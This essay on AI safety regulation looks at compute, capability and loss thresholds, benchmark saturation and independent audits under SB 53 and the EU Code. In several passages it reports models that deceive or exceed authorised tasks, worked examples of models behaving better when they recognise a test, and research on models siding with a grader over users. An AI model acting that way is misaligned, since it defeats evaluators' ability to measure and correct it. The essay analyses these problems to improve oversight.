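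Publishing a framework is not difficult. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, released a template based on the Code and SB 53, with example wording and blanks. It warned users that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Many of the Code's measures also resemble existing company practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

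### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that risk tiers require people to decide how much risk they will accept, and that they set a definite point at which stronger precautions start. How definite that point is depends on how the threshold is worded. The table compares thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the versions the Future of Life Institute (2025) used to compare eight developers that November.

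| Threshold | What an outsider would need in order to test it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons: the model gives "meaningful" help to novices in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A trial on harmless stand-in tasks, and a decision on what "meaningful" means |
| Anthropic, weapons: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The same, and a choice of what to compare the model with |
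| OpenAI, self-improvement: AI produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The dates of the company's training runs, and a definition of "generational" |
| Anthropic, AI research: progress in one year equals two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Figures on computing power and algorithms that companies rarely publish |

An independent laboratory could run the weapons trial by recruiting people with basic training, giving the model to half of them, and scoring everyone on the stand-in tasks. If 20 per cent succeeded without the model and 40 per cent with it, the laboratory would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Competent laboratories would probably find similar gaps, but they might disagree about whether 20 points is "meaningful". OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is a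 good idea, because a comparison with last year's tools would let the risk rise a little with each model. But the baseline gets harder to reproduce every year, since ordinary search engines now answer questions with AI.

Anthropic's research threshold looks the most exact of the four. The 2025 policy measured progress by effective training compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year would be growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

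In November 2026 an outsider tried to apply a version of this threshold. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

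Cotra's reading is reasonable, but careful readers could still disagree about it. METR's range includes values well below two, and its baseline starts about when the 2025 policy's baseline ends. METR also measured scores on a capability index instead of effective compute. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than the earlier average, doubling that pace would comfortably exceed the threshold.

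The public cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had found that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR could ask more than two dozen questions about that report, but ordinary readers have to trust METR's review.

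### A dropped commitment and a shelved model

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's November report on a statement by the company's critics. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, and it supports a common rule. But the change also shows how weakly a company is bound by a criterion it writes itself. It can loosen the criterion under competitive pressure, as a ladder maker could lower its own limit from 150 kg to 120 kg when a rival's ladder sold better.

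Publication laws do not prevent a developer from changing its own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The EU Code of Practice goes somewhat further by allowing a signatory to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, but the signatory defines what is acceptable.

In September, however, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such a delay costs a company money in a fiercely competitive market, so it is good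 evidence that internal criteria can have force. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it met the same standards.

The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's recent announcements. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The critic still believes that some delay happened, because Anthropic had also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal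 risk. SB 53's ban on false statements could give safety frameworks similar weight, but only if someone can discover the falsehood.

### Counting operations

The laws contain one precise criterion, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

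A developer can calculate the total number of operations from its own records. If 20,000 chips each average 5 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. Anyone with the logs would get nearly the same answer, so the criterion is reliable for insiders. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips a company used and for how long, and their estimates are often wrong.

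The threshold determines which models the rules cover, so its validity depends on whether the most dangerous models are above it. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the two counts are comparable.

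California's definition therefore misses some of the models it was presumably meant for. Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold, but SB 53 doesn't require the safety reports that the company publishes on smaller ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because they rely on this threshold. Since June Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

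Lowering the number buys only a little time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or a little over 15 months.

The threshold also catches too many models as companies build larger computing clusters. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria based on capability,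 or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. In Kaplow's terms, a fixed compute threshold becomes both overinclusive and underinclusive, because it catches mediocre models that took a lot of computing and misses excellent ones that took little.

Supporters can defend the compute threshold as a filter, and it has real advantages in that role. A developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it, which no capability test can tell them, and crossing it triggers legal duties rather than a verdict on the model. The EU is also better protected than California, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities justify it. But an international agreement that relied on monitoring large clusters would have no such option, and backslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need less computing than anyone monitors.

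### A limit on loss

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies could agree on common loss limits, and each would promise not to go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a better measure than a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

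Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed why loss would make a poor limit on its own. The main reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores on an index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
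| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the figure once it becomes a limit, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

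Loss would also be hard to measure consistently. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. A standard could fix this by prescribing both, much as W3C could have named the browsers. No drafting would close the gap between loss and capability, though, because that is a problem of validity. Kaplan therefore prefers to combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the company. Lorica (2026) largely agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and would give equal attention to how much of the development work AI does itself.

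### Tests that run out

Capability tests measure what people worry about, but they quickly become outdated. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues reported in the paper introducing it that the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. The tools account for some of the gain, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise averages about three points a month.

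If a standard from January 2025 had required an outside audit for any model that scored above 50 per cent, it would have covered no models at first. Less than two years later, it would have covered the leading models without helping regulators tell them apart. Writing a standard takes more than twice that long, even at the four-year average that the Commission is aiming for.

Saturation matters most when developers use tests to rule out danger. If a model fails tasks that are much easier than a real attack, it almost certainly can't carry out the attack. If it passes, the tasks were too easy to show whether it could. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post from METR, describes how companies and researchers built harder and harder tests for this purpose and how models kept catching up.

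Anthropic ran into the problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy had a threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, and the model had saturated most of the automated tests for that threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tooling could make the model such a replacement within three months. This would be weak evidence even from a random sample, because if 17 per cent of all staff had thought it could, a sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20 (0.83^16). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision but wrote that the process behind it was "breaking down".

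Here a testable criterion became general although its wording did not change. Anthropic's later reports again contain measurements. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent, up from 54.8 per cent for an earlier model (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic will need to replace that test too when scores approach the maximum.

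### Models that recognise a test or please the grader

Even a new test can give the wrong result if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect laboratory tests, but a language model may notice on its own that a task looks artificial. The Code explicitly directs signatories to guard against models that deliberately underperform during evaluations.

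In an invented example, a model breaks its instructions in one task out of 100 when it takes the task to be real, but in only one out of 10,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate is then

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00208,

or about one in 480. A standard that allowed one violation in 400 would pass this model, although its true rate is four times the limit. Running the test ten times as often would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

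Real scores are open to the same doubt. IT之家 lists automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent safety reports, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that awareness of evaluations has also grown, and nobody can yet say exactly how much of the apparent improvement in larger models it explains.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it would follow. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Because the beliefs were planted and the training run left out the usual safety training, the experiment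 doesn't show how often released models do this. It does suggest that a standard's tests become less informative if developers train on similar tasks, because a model may learn what the test rewards without acquiring the property the test is supposed to show.

The EU responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal by measuring cars' emissions on the road, and the Code takes a first step toward an equivalent for AI models. Signatories must monitor their models after release and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings. Exceptions apply to models no riskier than one already assessed.

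### Who should check

The Code requires independent evaluators before a release. A company may go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires outside testing before release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants federal legislation to go further and require companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and that the government could block a release. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside each company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic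 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors.

An embedded evaluator could verify much of what critics call unobservable, including the start of a training run or a 14-day waiting period. The waiting period is easy to test because the evaluator needs only two dates and a record of how the company used the model. But the evaluator cannot tell from the dates what the company has to find out during the wait, or what happens if it finds something bad.

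Licensed testers whom developers choose and pay would have the same reason to be lenient as the certifiers of management systems. The stakes could be large. For example, SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed protecting certified developers in some lawsuits.

Other proposals grade the audit itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they have enough access to detect deception by the company, which could support a treaty between rival states. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the next one as an early goal for the most advanced. A graded label would show readers how much the auditor had to trust the company. METR's work at Anthropic would presumably rank above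 an ordinary pre-release test, even though outsiders can read only the redacted version. The level would not measure the model's safety, and buyers could easily misread a "level 4" audit as a top safety grade.

Some critics think developers should not shape these rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow down and argues against letting the industry regulate itself. Representative Greg Casar, who has sponsored a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, thinks slowing development is not enough. A ban would need to define what it prohibits, so Congress would again have to choose between a numerical threshold and a general phrase.

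### The case against fixing tests early

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policymakers expect them to play. If that is right, writing today's tests into law would give legal force to weak tests. A company that passed would have a defence and less reason to look for dangers the tests leave out. Developers might also find ways around the tests, as Kaplan expects them to do with a limit on loss. The Code addresses these risks by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour alongside any fixed tasks, and by defining "state of the art" as going beyond accepted best practice. The Commission's request for high-risk standards asks only for accepted practice.

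The argument is strong against writing particular questions and scores into law, but much weaker against setting rules for how developers test. Rules that require 80 people in each group of a trial, the same baseline for every model, or raw results from every test would not go out of date when models improve. Neither would a rule that bars developers from loosening a threshold after a model has crossed it. Waiting for better science also leaves companies free to write thresholds that they can later withdraw.

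As a compromise on timing, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8 to 74 per cent in slightly less than two years, so the guidance would have to contain the tests themselves. The experts also wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and warned that it was nobody's job there to follow developments at the frontier.
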